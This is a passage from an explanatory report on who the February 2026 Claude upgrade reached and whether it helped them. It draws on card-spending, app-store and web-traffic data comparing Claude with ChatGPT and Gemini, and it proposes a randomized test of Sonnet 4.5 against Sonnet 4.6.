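*Claude is getting consumers to spend real money on AI* (Frommer, 2026) reports Consumer Edge card data for March. OpenAI had about five times as many paying accounts in the United States as Anthropic, but Anthropic's customers spent an average of $63 that month, compared with $22 for OpenAI's.

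An average of $63 is far above the $20 price of Pro. If customers paid only for subscriptions, about a quarter would have to be on the $200 plan, or more than half on the $100 plan, with the rest on Pro, to produce that average. Some customers also buy extra usage. The money therefore comes largely from heavy users, who were probably not choosing between Pro and the free plan.

This pattern is older than the upgrade. Charles River Associates' *Three Bets on AIs Future* (2026), an analysis of app-store data up to December 2025, found that Gemini had about 25 times as many users as Claude, but Claude earned 61% more from its mobile apps. Google can afford to earn little from Gemini subscriptions because Gemini also supports the company's other products.

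Claude kept gaining paying users after the winter. The Next Web's *Claude is winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned* (2026) reports an analysis of card payments by 28 million Americans, in which the number paying for Claude rose by 75% between January and June. Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026 Report* (2026) puts Claude's monthly revenue per American mobile user at $2.76 in May, up from less than 50 cents the previous September. Both figures exclude business contracts.

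### Who was reached

In principle, the February upgrade was available to any adult with an internet connection in a country where Anthropic offers Claude. Account holders must be at least 18, which excludes most school pupils, and China and Russia are not supported countries. Similarweb still records some visits to Claude's website from both, so a visit doesn't always mean someone could use the service.

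Apptopia's panel data suggested in June that about 43% of American mobile phone users had never used a chatbot app. eMarketer forecast that Claude would reach 5.4% of American internet users a week and Gemini 21.8%, about four times as many.

Lack of awareness explains only part of the difference. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) reports on a survey of people, most of whom already used AI. Between 77% and 79% had heard of Claude, but only about a third had used it in the past month, even though it had a free plan. Nearly everyone knew of ChatGPT and Gemini, and 58.2% named ChatGPT as their main assistant.

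The OECD study used Similarweb data to estimate what share of each age group in 37 countries visited ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. In February 2026, more than half of those aged 25 to 34 did so, but only about 8% of those aged 65 and over. Older groups are slowly catching up, with people aged 35 and over making up 48% of visitors, compared with 38% two years earlier.

The same study suggests that Claude's users were a more professional group than ChatGPT's. In 2025, the websites most closely associated with Claude's visitors included Notion, LinkedIn and two sites used by programmers, GitHub and Stack Overflow. For ChatGPT, they were Google, YouTube, Instagram, Reddit and Facebook.

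Claude and ChatGPT conversations differed in a similar way. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on what people do with Claude, which found that computer and mathematical tasks accounted for 35% of conversations in the Claude app in February 2026. OpenAI's study of ChatGPT, which ran to mid-2025, found that more than 70% of messages were unrelated to work.

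People in technical jobs are likely to be better educated and better paid than average, so these findings suggest that the upgrade first reached people who already had advantages. The evidence is indirect, because the OECD study breaks users down by age, sex and country but not by income or schooling. It also counts free users and subscribers together, so a student on the free plan and an engineer on the $200 plan would both appear only as visitors who also use GitHub.

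Income only partly explains why Claude's popularity varies between countries. In September, its share of visits to the seven assistants was 15.5% in Australia and 13% in Britain, but 4.7% in Brazil and 3.4% in Vietnam. Yet its share was higher in India (11.7%) and Indonesia (11%) than in Germany (9.8%) or Japan (6.3%). India was also its second-largest source of visits, after the United States.

For many people in India or Indonesia, $20 a month is a large expense, so the free plan probably matters more there than in Australia. Separate counts of free and paid accounts by country would settle this, but Similarweb can't determine which plan a visitor has.

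### From use to benefit

Even if the upgrade led more people to use Claude, they didn't necessarily get more done, and visits and session times are poor measures of whether they did. A person may spend longer on the site because Claude is doing more useful work, or because it keeps making errors in a spreadsheet.

Anthropic's Economic Index comes somewhat closer to measuring whether Claude's output was useful, because it looks at the content of conversations. In June 2026, it classified 93% of them as producing an artifact, meaning a piece of finished output. That figure includes Cowork, which free users didn't have, and it doesn't measure whether the output was correct or what the user needed.

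A stronger model could help less skilled people either more or less than it helps skilled ones. When Claude writes a spreadsheet formula correctly, someone who can't write one benefits more than an accountant who could have done it alone. But the accountant knows what to ask for and is more likely to notice when the formula adds up the wrong column. Sonnet 4.6 would help the beginner more if it made fewer such mistakes, but would make little difference if the beginner's main problem was explaining the task.

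A fair test would give people the same task, such as a household budget, and randomly assign them Sonnet 4.5 or Sonnet 4.6 under the free plan's limits. Graders would score the budgets without knowing which model each person used. Comparing the improvement among people with low and high incomes, or with and without spreadsheet experience, would show who gained from Sonnet 4.6. A third group working without AI would show whether the free plan helped at all.
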